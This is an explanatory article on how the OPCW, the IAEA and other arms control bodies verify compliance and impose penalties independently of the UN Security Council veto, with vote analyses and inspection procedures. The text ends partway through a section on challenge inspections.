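# How arms control treaty bodies can verify compliance and impose consequences without the UN Security Council

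## The Security Council veto and what it means to be independent of it

Arms control treaties commit states to limit a class of weapons or give it up. Each state that joins takes the risk that its rivals will cheat, so the stronger treaties come with an organisation that checks compliance and responds to violations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to military use. A treaty body is an organisation that a treaty creates to carry it out, and a state party is a state that has joined the treaty.

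Treaty bodies have no armies and can impose only modest penalties. Both the OPCW and the IAEA report grave violations to the United Nations Security Council, the only international body that can order all states to impose sanctions or authorise them to use force. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such measures, and the state under suspicion may be one of them or an ally of one. How much a treaty body can still do when the Council is blocked depends on the body's design.

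### The Council and the veto

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on it permanently, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25), so the Council can bind them on matters of peace and security. It first determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force, such as a trade embargo or the cutting of diplomatic ties (Article 41), or take military action (Article 42). The General Assembly may discuss the same matters but can only make recommendations. On paper, it cannot do even that while the Council is dealing with a case, unless the Council asks it to.

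The veto comes from Article 27 of the UN Charter, although the Charter never uses the word. Procedural decisions need the votes of any nine of the Council's fifteen members. All other decisions need at least nine votes, including those of the five permanent members, so a vote against by any one of the five defeats a draft even if the other fourteen members support it. By settled practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, though the text does not say so.

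The veto is also hard to get around. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, but sanctions fall under Chapter VII, where a permanent member may vote on its own case. The General Assembly can suspend or expel a state from the UN only if the Council recommends it. No amendment to the Charter takes effect until all five permanent members have ratified it (Article 108), so none can lose the veto against its will.

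### The parts of a treaty body

The OPCW has the usual structure, set out in *Article VIII* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. All states parties sit in the conference, which normally meets once a year, adopts the budget and reviews compliance. The conference elects a 41-member governing board, the Executive Council, for two-year terms, and the board runs the organisation's business between conference meetings. A permanent secretariat under a director-general does the technical work and includes a unit of inspectors, the inspectorate. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments undertake not to try to influence them.

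The IAEA Statute of 1956 provides for the same three parts but divides power among them differently. The Board of Governors controls the staff, decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can cut off technical assistance on its own authority. It needs the General Conference only to suspend a state's membership rights. At the OPCW, the conference is the principal organ, and only it can impose penalties beyond a request to put things right. The two organisations count majorities differently, but in both each member has one vote and none has a veto.

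### From declaration to consequence

Cases move through a treaty body in roughly the same order. A state first submits a declaration of its relevant stocks, plants and activities. Inspectors then visit to compare the declaration with what is there. If they cannot reconcile the two, the secretariat takes its doubts to the governing board, and a treaty organ may adopt a finding of non-compliance, which is a formal decision that the state has breached its obligations.

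Attribution, which people often confuse with a finding, is a published conclusion that names who carried out a prohibited act. Inspectors can establish that someone dropped chlorine on a town without being able or permitted to name the culprit, and for several years the OPCW's mandate in Syria only covered establishing whether chemical weapons had been used. The consequence follows the finding or attribution and can range from a request to remedy the breach to collective measures by the other members.

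The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out this path in unusual detail. *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Dorn and Scott, 1995) traces it from verification and clarification, through the evaluation of compliance and requests for rectification, to sanctions and referral to the UN. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the treaty clearly divides responsibilities among its organs.

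Under Article IX of the Convention, a state party that suspects another of a breach can ask the governing board to obtain an explanation. The board forwards the request within 24 hours, and the suspected state has ten days to answer. A state party can also demand an inspection on the suspected state's territory, with or without asking for an explanation first. The board reviews the inspectors' report and, if it thinks a breach has occurred, can ask the state to redress the situation by a set date. If the state misses the deadline, Article XII allows the conference to suspend the state's rights on the board's recommendation. Where the violation threatens serious damage to the treaty's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures to all members. The conference refers particularly grave cases to the Security Council, but the board can do so itself if the matter is also urgent.

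### Five questions

A permanent member's veto could interrupt this sequence at any of several places, or could prevent the body from existing at all. It therefore makes little sense to call a body simply "independent" or "dependent". Five questions separate the possibilities:

1. Who can create the body, and who can end it?
2. Who can start an inspection?
3. Who decides that a breach has occurred?
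4. Who imposes the consequence?
5. Who pays for the body and appoints its head?

A body is independent on a given question if the answer involves no decision that a permanent member could veto in the Security Council. The OPCW is independent on all five questions. Its states parties created it by treaty, any one of them can request an inspection, its own organs judge compliance and impose penalties, its members share the costs, and the conference appoints the director-general on the governing board's recommendation.

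The standard concerns only the Council's legal power over a body. The five permanent members have other ways to influence such bodies. They may sit on governing boards, they pay some of the largest contributions, and their nationals work in secretariats. This influence can be considerable, but a state that uses it has to persuade or outvote others, whereas it can veto a Council resolution alone.

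A duty to report to the Council makes a treaty body dependent on it only if the body can do nothing further after reporting. The IAEA's Board must inform the Council when it finds non-compliance, but the IAEA Statute also allows the agency to take measures under its own rules, so the Board need not wait for the Council's answer.

A finding from a credible organisation gives governments grounds to impose their own sanctions or export controls, and they lose those grounds if the inspection never takes place. States have also worked to continue monitoring where they had no new penalty to offer, as they did over North Korea in 2024. Still, a finding that nobody enforces may change little, which is the main reason to doubt that treaty bodies can restrain a powerful state.

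### The Biological Weapons Convention: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but has almost none of this machinery. It has no governing board or inspectorate, only periodic meetings of its states parties and a small Implementation Support Unit. States that suspect a violation can consult one another under Article V. If that fails, Article VI, as quoted in a United Nations (2004) background paper, allows a state party that "finds" another in breach to lodge a complaint with the Security Council, together with all possible evidence. The accusing state therefore makes the finding itself, and the Council decides whether to investigate.

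Article VI went unused for almost half a century, until Russia filed a complaint on 24 October 2022 about biological laboratories in Ukraine that it linked to the United States. The draft resolution that came with the complaint, described in Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), proposed that the Council set up a commission, which would report by 30 November. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no such biological weapons programmes and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. According to a United Nations summary of his remarks, he also said that Article VI gives no guidance on what kind of investigation the Council might open.

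The Council voted on 2 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022). Russia and China voted for the draft, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes and got two, so it would have failed even without the veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records the abstainers' reasons. Ireland, Albania and Norway saw no credible evidence. Mexico doubted that any commission could do the work in 28 days, and Norway objected that the state making the complaint had also written the resolution.

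Russia's proposed commission would have consisted of all fifteen Council members, including Russia as the accuser and the United States as one of the two accused states. Both also voted on whether to create it. The Council's general power to investigate disputes comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, and parties to a dispute must abstain from votes under that chapter. Whether that rule covered this draft is arguable, but it plainly had no effect. Even if the evidence had been strong, the United States could have vetoed the inquiry. No inspectorate existed to settle the facts, so the meeting ended with the United States still insisting that it had rebutted every allegation and China still insisting that questions remained open. India and Brazil both concluded that the Convention needs a binding verification protocol.

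The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no verification body. States parties have a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification. Its August 2026 session closed on 21 August with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left after that session. The group's deadline is in December, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Separately, the General Assembly has empowered the UN Secretary-General to investigate the reported use of biological weapons, but this power does not extend to suspicious laboratories.

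### Bodies that the Council created

The Charter allows the Council to set up subsidiary organs (Article 29), and such organs have carried out some of the most intrusive inspections on record. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and established the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find them and oversee their destruction. The IAEA took on the nuclear part. UNSCOM could choose its own sites and on paper had a right of unrestricted access, without the protection for sensitive installations that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected state. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which succeeded UNSCOM in December 1999, had equally broad powers.

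So both commissions were independent of the Council in starting inspections, but not by most of the other tests. The Council had created them, used their reports to judge whether Iraq was in breach, and controlled both the sanctions and the Iraqi oil revenue that paid for UNMOVIC. When the permanent members disagreed over Iraq, the inspectors had no other authority to turn to. UNSCOM's teams left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNMOVIC's teams did not enter the country until nearly four years later.

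One argument for acting through the Council is that a treaty body can inspect only states that have joined the treaty. Iraq did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2009, and in 1991 the Council could impose inspections on it when no conference of states parties could have.

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC also had no expiry date, which mattered because a veto blocks new decisions but leaves existing ones in force. The Council could close UNMOVIC only by adopting a resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed, and it did not adopt one until June 2007, more than four years after the last inspection. International lawyers call this power to block termination the reverse veto. If a mandate lapses unless the Council renews it, a permanent member can end inspections by vetoing the renewal.

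The Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, which OPCW inspectors had no mandate to do at the time. Its mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel* reports that eleven members voted for an American draft to extend it by a year, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed. Russia vetoed further attempts that November, and the mechanism ended. The investigators had named perpetrators without needing the Council's approval, but they could do so only as long as the Council kept renewing their mandate. In a June 2018 decision that no permanent member could veto, the OPCW's members gave the task of identifying perpetrators to their own secretariat.

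### The North Korea panel and its successor

The Council's Panel of Experts on North Korea ended in much the same way. From 2009 it worked under the Council's sanctions committee, advising the Council on how well UN sanctions against North Korea were working. It produced reports but had no right to inspect anything in North Korea. Its last report ran to 615 pages and described oil smuggling and continued production of fissile material. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal and China abstained. Russia's delegation complained that others had used the panel "to channel unfounded insinuations against the Russian Federation" (quoted in Stars and Stripes, 2025). The mandate expired on 30 April (WorldECR, *South Korea-US-Japan launch new mechanism to monitor North Korea sanctions*, 2024).

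The sanctions stayed in force because the Council had adopted them without an end date, and Russia could not lift them by its vote alone. It could only remove the people who reported on violations. Russia had an interest in doing so because by then it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

The United States immediately said it would look for an alternative, according to Davenport's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (2024). In October 2024 eleven states announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team and promised in its founding statement to publish information on violations and evasion of the existing UN sanctions. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) lists the members as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The team's steering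 committee first met in Washington in February 2025.

No Council vote can end this team, but it is not a treaty body, and nobody has a duty to cooperate with it. It cannot add companies or ships to the UN sanctions list, which only the Council and its committee can do. Unlike the old panel, it has no Russian and Chinese experts working on the same reports as the Americans. WorldECR (2025) summarises an analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which raises doubts about the team's effectiveness and legitimacy for similar reasons. A group of like-minded states can escape the veto quickly, but its conclusions will carry less weight with governments outside the group than those of an organisation to which nearly every state belongs. Organisations of that kind, such as the OPCW and the IAEA, are harder to build, but they offer both independence from the veto and conclusions that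 carry more weight.

### What the Council can still override

Even a treaty body that is independent on all five questions is legally subordinate to the Council. Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, a UN member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement if the two conflict. Members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so their obligations under those decisions also prevail over conflicting treaty obligations.

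The International Court of Justice applied the rule in 1992. Libya argued that a convention on aviation security entitled it to try the two Lockerbie bombing suspects itself. The Council had meanwhile adopted a binding resolution requiring Libya to comply with demands to surrender them, and the Court gave the resolution priority in a provisional ruling. The same reasoning would apply if the Council ordered states to exempt a country from a treaty body's trade restrictions.

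But Article 103 applies only when the Council has decided something. A vetoed draft resolution creates no obligations, so it cannot override the treaty. If the OPCW's conference suspended the voting rights of a state that Russia protects, Russia could not undo the suspension with a veto. It would need a new binding Council decision, with nine votes in favour and no vote against from China, France, the United Kingdom or the United States. As long as one permanent member supports the treaty body, the Council is very unlikely to overrule it.

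A treaty body can act without the Security Council but cannot overrule it. It also cannot authorise force, because the UN Charter reserves that power to the Council, although states may use force in self-defence. For this reason, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its conference of states parties to recommend collective measures only "in conformity with international law".

In the table below, "yes" means that a body can take the step without a Security Council decision that a permanent member could veto.

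| Body | Create or end it | Start an inspection | Decide on a breach | Impose a consequence | Pay and appoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes: states parties | No: complaint to the Council | No: no treaty organ with this task | No: Council | Yes, but only for a small support unit |
| UNSCOM and UNMOVIC | No: Council | Yes: the commission itself | No: Council | No: Council | No: terms set by the Council |
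| Joint Investigative Mechanism | No: Council | In part: own inquiries within the mandate | Yes, for attribution | No: Council | In part: UN Secretary-General, within the mandate |
| North Korea Panel of Experts | No: Council | No right to inspect | No: advice to the Council | No: Council | In part: UN Secretary-General, in consultation with the Council's committee |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | Yes: eleven states | No right to inspect | In part: published conclusions, no formal finding | No: publicity only | Yes: participating states |
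| OPCW | Yes: states parties | Yes: any state party, or the secretariat for routine visits | Yes: governing board and conference | Yes, short of force | Yes: states parties |
| IAEA | Yes: member states | Yes: secretariat, under agreements with the state | Yes: governing board, with a duty to inform the Council | Yes: loss of assistance and membership rights | Yes: member states |

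## Who sits on the governing board and how it votes

No single state can block a decision at the IAEA or the OPCW, but a group of states sometimes can. The size of the group needed depends on who sits on the governing board and how it counts votes. The two organisations differ enough on these points that the same votes could comfortably pass a resolution at one and defeat it at the other.

### The IAEA Board of Governors

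The IAEA has 182 member states, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), and 35 of them sit on the Board. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates some of these members and the General Conference elects the rest. Each year the Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any area that has none of the top ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members, 20 of them by fixed quotas for each area and two from groups of areas that share a seat.

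Elected members serve for two years and cannot win another term in the same category straight afterwards. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again every year, and the leading nuclear states never leave. The IAEA's (2025) list of Board members for 2025–26 includes all five permanent members of the Security Council. Before the agency opened, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked for the US government on the negotiations, wrote in *Atoms for Peace* that the top five "atomic powers" could claim effectively permanent membership for as long as they kept their lead. They meant the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and Canada, all of which, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, were still on the Board in 2026.

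A state can also stay on the Board by changing the category of its seat. Brazil sat on the 2025–26 Board and in September 2026 won election for 2026–28, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). The Statute allowed this because Brazil had held its earlier seat by designation rather than election.

The negotiators had considered giving the nuclear powers more influence on the Board. Bechhoefer and Stein describe a proposal to weight votes by contributions, which the negotiators dropped largely because they could not compare contributions of different materials. They also rejected formal permanent seats because they found no criteria that would hold over the long term. The first draft, by eight states, had a Board of 16, six of them elected. As more states joined the talks, the Board grew to 23, ten of them elected. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and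 Syria proposed an amendment to give Africa and the Middle East a larger share, but it failed on a 26–26 tie. The United States and the Soviet Union both urged the founding conference not to change the formula. The strongest states could therefore count on seats on the Board, but they had no veto.

Members have argued about the formula ever since. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), records enlargements that took effect in 1963 and 1973. In 1999 the General Conference approved a further amendment that would expand the Board to 43 seats, but it is still not in force. Two thirds of all members must accept it, so a government that never acts on it has the same effect as one that refuses.

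Twelve member states cannot sit on the Board because they belong to none of the eight areas. The Arms Control Association reported that Kazakhstan brought a resolution on the problem to the General Conference, which adopted it by 99 votes to 2 with 16 abstentions. Kazakhstan's deputy foreign minister called it a step toward "restoring justice". The twelve still had no area in September 2026.

### The OPCW Executive Council

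The OPCW's governing board has 41 members and no permanent seats. Article VIII of the Convention, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each of five regional groups a fixed number of seats. Each group chooses its own candidates, and the conference then elects them. Within each group, some seats go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industries, judged by internationally published data. The phrase "as a rule" gives the groups some discretion, and they must also weigh other regional factors.

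The table compares these seats with the size of each group in late 2020. The group sizes come from *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench.

| Regional group | States parties | Seats | Seats for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 56 | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 7 | 3 |
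| Western Europe and others | 29 | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | – | 1 | – |
| Total | 193 | 41 | 16 |

The "others" in the Western group include the United States, Canada and Australia. About a third of the group's states can sit on the Executive Council at once, compared with about a sixth of African and Asian states. The Western group benefits from the industry criterion, much as the nuclear powers benefit from the technology criterion in Vienna.

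The main difference from the IAEA is that a major power can lose its seat. OPCW's *Executive Council* lists China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as members for 2024–25, but not Russia, which had failed to win election.

### The rules for decisions

The IAEA Board decides most questions by a majority of members present and voting, but the amount of the budget requires two thirds of them. A simple majority can extend the two-thirds requirement to other questions. The Board cannot meet without a quorum of two thirds of all its members, or 24 of 35.

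The OPCW Executive Council calculates majorities from its full membership of 41, regardless of how many attend. Decisions on substance need two thirds, or 28 votes, and decisions on procedure need a simple majority, or 21. The Convention sets a different threshold for stopping one type of inspection.

In the OPCW's conference, members must first try to settle matters of substance by consensus, meaning that nobody formally objects. If they cannot, the chair must postpone the vote for 24 hours, seek agreement during that time, and report back before it ends. The conference can then decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. The Trench explains that "present and voting" covers only states that vote yes or no. Procedural questions need a simple majority of those states.

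Article VIII prevents a coalition with a bare majority from avoiding the two-thirds rule in either OPCW organ by calling a disputed matter procedural. If members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, it is treated as one unless the majority required for substantive decisions votes otherwise.

### What the rules do to real votes

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports 23 votes for, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions. That makes 34, so one of the 35 members did not take part. Only the 26 yes and no votes counted, and the resolution needed 14 of them. Under the OPCW Executive Council's rule, it would have needed 24 votes from the 35 members and failed by one.

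Two earlier resolutions on Iran had less support. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. In June 2026 it demanded information on Iran's enriched uranium by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to Anews.

The OPCW Executive Council voted on 9 July 2020 to act on a report that blamed Syria for chemical attacks. TRT World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to take action on Syria sarin attacks* (2020) reports 29 votes for, three against (Russia, China and Iran) and nine abstentions. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) describes this as a large majority, and it was 91% of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. But the decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained, even with only three states opposing it.

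In April 2021 the OPCW's conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Another 14 states had registered for the session but were out of the room or had lost their vote over unpaid contributions, and 43 had not registered at all. The 87 states in favor cast 85% of the yes and no votes but made up 45% of the 193 members.

The table compares these results and adds the conference's June 2018 decision on identifying perpetrators in Syria. "Votes cast" means yes and no votes only.

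| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Share of votes cast | Share of all members | Result if two thirds of all members were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 86% | 54% | Fails by 5 |
| IAEA Board, June 2026 | 21–3–10 | 88% | 60% | Fails by 3 |
| IAEA Board, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | 88% | 66% | Fails by 1 |
| OPCW Executive Council, July 2020 | 29–3–9 | 91% | 71% | Passes by 1 (its actual rule) |
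| OPCW conference, June 2018 | 82–24–27 | 77% | 42% | Fails by 47 |
| OPCW conference, April 2021 | 87–15–34 | 85% | 45% | Fails by 42 |

The last column measures only how demanding the rules are. Sponsors draft resolutions and states vote on them knowing the threshold. If the sponsors of the September 2026 resolution had needed a 24th vote, they would have worked harder for it or changed the text, and might well have got it.

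### Abstainers and blocking minorities

On the OPCW Executive Council, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, because the Council calculates majorities from its full membership. A government that abstains to avoid offending either side therefore helps the state under suspicion in practice. Abstaining is neutral only on boards that count just the votes cast.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an advocacy think tank in Washington, classed 38 OPCW members as frequent abstainers in a memo (FDD, 2021). It argued that their abstentions make the Executive Council's two-thirds threshold harder to reach and urged the United States to use its good relations with many of them to win their votes. Its similar complaint about the conference is weaker, because states that abstain there are left out of the count.

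The rules also determine how many votes it takes to block a decision. On the IAEA Board, opponents have to match the number of supporters, because a tie defeats a resolution. Opponents fell far short of this in the Iran votes. Even if the eight abstainers and the absent member had all joined the three opponents in September 2026, the resolution would have passed by 23 to 12. On the same assumption, the June 2025 resolution would have passed by 19 to 16. All three Iran resolutions had the support of more than half of the Board's full membership, so none of them needed abstentions to pass.

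Opponents can also block the Board by denying it a quorum. Twelve members did not vote for the September 2026 resolution. If all twelve had stayed away, the 23 supporters would have been one short of the 24 members the Board needs to do business. The Statute allows such a boycott, but the abstainers would have to act together with the opponents, and a state that abstains has usually chosen to avoid that.

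Fourteen members of the OPCW Executive Council can block a decision on a matter of substance, even if none of them votes against it. In July 2020, 12 members withheld their support, two too few to block a decision.

Under the two-thirds rule in the OPCW's conference, opponents can block a decision if they have more than half as many votes as its supporters. In April 2021, the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights. Opponents needed 44 votes to block the suspension, so they would have succeeded if 29 of the abstainers had voted with them.

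### Consensus and the threat of a vote

Diplomats prefer consensus because a state finds it harder to reject a decision later if it did not object at the time. The OPCW describes its Executive Council as generally guided by consensus in practice. But consensus gives every member a veto, including the accused state if it sits on the body that decides.

The Syrian case showed this drawback. The OPCW's 2018 review conference ended without a final report, which The Trench attributes to disagreement over the wording on Syria and to the United States' refusal to recognise the State of Palestine as a party to the treaty. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that talks on a consensus text also failed in April 2021, but that the conference then adopted a draft led by France and supported by 46 other states. Syria voted against its own suspension,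 but its vote had the same weight as any other state's.

The 24-hour postponement makes sense because it provides some of the benefit of consensus without the veto. Sponsors have to hear objections before they can vote. Objecting states know a vote will follow, so they gain more by asking for acceptable changes than by refusing everything. The delay gives both sides a last chance to settle a small dispute, though one day is too short to settle a serious one.

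How much sponsors must compromise depends largely on how many votes they need. At the OPCW Executive Council, they usually need the support of states that would rather abstain, so they have to offer those states something. On the IAEA Board, sponsors with 18 firm votes can pass a resolution without anyone else's support. They still have a political reason to seek more votes, because the accused state can more easily dismiss a narrow result. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the September 2026 resolution also expressed support for a diplomatic solution. The sponsors gave up little by including this, and it probably made it easier for hesitant governments to vote yes.

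After the vote, Iran's mission in Vienna objected that the Board had adopted the text "nonconsensually". This was accurate, but a consensus requirement would have let Russia, China or Niger block the resolution alone, leaving the Board no better able to act than the Security Council.

### Whether majority voting lets one bloc rule

Majority voting is arguably fairer than the veto, because a state needs the support of others to block a decision. Russia and China voted against the OPCW's decisions of July 2020 and April 2021 and the IAEA's decision of September 2026, but all three passed.

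Russia, China and Iran argue that the West has taken control of the vote. After the OPCW's July 2020 decision on Syria, Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative in Vienna, wrote that "everything was politically motivated", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*. Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, called the investigation behind the decision flawed. In 2021 Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, accused Western states of using the OPCW as a tool for regime change in Syria. In September 2026 China, Russia and Iran said jointly that reporting Iran to the Security Council risked politicising a technical matter.

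The vote counts do not support the strongest version of this charge. The 2025–26 IAEA Board had twelve NATO members plus Australia and Japan, so at least nine of the 23 votes to report Iran came from other states. On the OPCW Executive Council, the Western and Eastern European groups together hold 15 seats. Russia held one of these in July 2020 and voted against, so at least 15 of the 29 votes in favour came from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some of those states may be close American allies, but the West could not have won without them. In the April 2021 conference, according to The Trench, supporters outnumbered opponents in every region, including by 11 to 1 in Africa, 14 to 2 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 16 to 9 in Asia.

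A weaker version of the charge still holds. The 11 African states that voted for the suspension were about a fifth of the African states parties, and the 16 Asian states were less than a third of the Asian ones. The Western and Eastern European groups cast 46 votes for it, which would have been enough on their own against 15 opponents, provided that 97 members attended to make a quorum. Less than a quarter of the OPCW's members could therefore have carried the decision while most of the rest abstained or stayed away. The same two groups also cast 46 votes for the June 2018 decision, but with 24 opponents they would have fallen just short without votes from other regions.

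The Western group was also unusually disciplined, with 28 yes votes and one abstention both times. The Trench attributes the steady support in the two European groups to European Union coordination. Elsewhere, many governments changed position. Across all 193 member states, 64 changed category between the two votes, counting absence and failure to register as categories. Eight states, including India, South Africa and Viet Nam, went from opposing to abstaining, and six, including Mexico, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, went from supporting to abstaining. Only Botswana and the Philippines switched from no to yes, and no state switched from yes to no.

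The bloc is real, but it wins without outside votes only while other states choose not to vote against it. Those states can end its advantage at any meeting, whereas no state outside the five permanent members of the Security Council can end the veto. The Trench warns that if governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America come to see these votes as a contest between East and West, they may stop taking sides. Decisions would then gradually lose legitimacy as they came to rest on fewer states.

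There is some evidence that the wider membership does not simply follow the United States. Days after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, Iran won a seat on the committee that organises the IAEA's General Conference, despite American efforts to prevent it. This account comes from Iran's own mission, as reported by the Iranian state outlet PressTV in *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026). The seat also carries little power.

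The objection that voting politicises technical matters is harder to answer with numbers. Inspectors can establish what happened at a site, and governments should not vote on those findings. But someone has to decide how to respond to the inspectors' report, and that decision is political under any rule. If it requires consensus, the accused state's closest ally can block a response.

A higher voting threshold protects against control by a bloc better than a veto does. No two regional groups on the OPCW Executive Council together hold the 28 votes needed for a decision on substance, so every such decision needs support from at least three groups. The IAEA Board could not have adopted any of its three Iran resolutions with a threshold that high, though none of them drew more than three votes against.

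## Who can order an inspection and who can stop it

Most inspections go ahead without a vote by the governing board, although boards do vote on what to do with inspectors' reports. In a routine inspection, the secretariat visits a site that the state has declared. The IAEA can request a special inspection when it considers its information about a state inadequate. In a challenge inspection, one state party demands that the OPCW inspect a site in another. Special and challenge inspections usually imply suspicion, so the rules on who can order or block them matter much more than for routine inspections.

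### Routine inspections

States agree to the terms of routine inspections in advance, and no organ votes on whether each visit should take place. Any state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all its nuclear material. For each nuclear plant, a facility attachment sets out how often inspectors come and which parts of the plant they can routinely enter, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020).

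The OPCW routinely inspects plants that make chemicals listed in the Convention's three schedules. It also inspects a small sample of other chemical plants, which a computer program selects by location and type. Tucker reported in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that 77 states had declared 5,225 of these other plants by November 2006. About 10 to 15% of them had equipment flexible enough to make warfare agents or their ingredients. Yet inspectors spent only 1,272 days at these other plants in 2005, compared with 15,519 days monitoring the destruction of old weapons.

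States have since destroyed the large declared stockpiles, so inspectors have more time for industrial plants. But some developing countries with chemical industries opposed more visits to the unlisted plants because they would have to host more inspections. Governments therefore argue over how many routine inspections there should be, although they do not choose the sites.

### Special inspections and the North Korean refusal

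A special inspection allows the IAEA to look beyond what it sees on routine visits. Other states cannot order one, but they can give the agency information that leads it to request one. A government can also invite one on its own territory. In May 1992 Romania told the IAEA that its previous regime had secretly experimented with reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and asked for a special inspection to verify this.

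North Korea refused a special inspection. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude a safeguards agreement until 1992. When it declared its nuclear material and facilities, the inspectors' results did not match its account of how it had separated plutonium. The IAEA gave North Korea several chances to explain during the autumn of 1992, and requested the special inspection because the answers were unsatisfactory.

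The director-general reported the refusal to the Board of Governors in February 1993. On 25 February the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent". According to UNIDIR, this decision obliged North Korea to grant access. North Korea refused again and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council.

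The Board went from demanding access to making a formal finding in only five weeks, and no permanent member could have vetoed either step. But it did not get the inspection. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In spring 1994, it unloaded fuel from a reactor without letting inspectors carry out their standard checks. The Board concluded that June that North Korea was preventing the agency from determining the reactor's history and whether anyone had diverted nuclear material from it.

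### A challenge inspection step by step

A challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention can cover any site on a state party's territory, declared or not. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the request must specify the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach, and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, but the director-general must give it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

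The director-general starts preparing the inspection as soon as the request meets the formal requirements. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in this decision. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Council's deliberations must not delay the inspection.

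The director-general chooses the inspection team, which cannot include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. A refusal is recorded in the final report.

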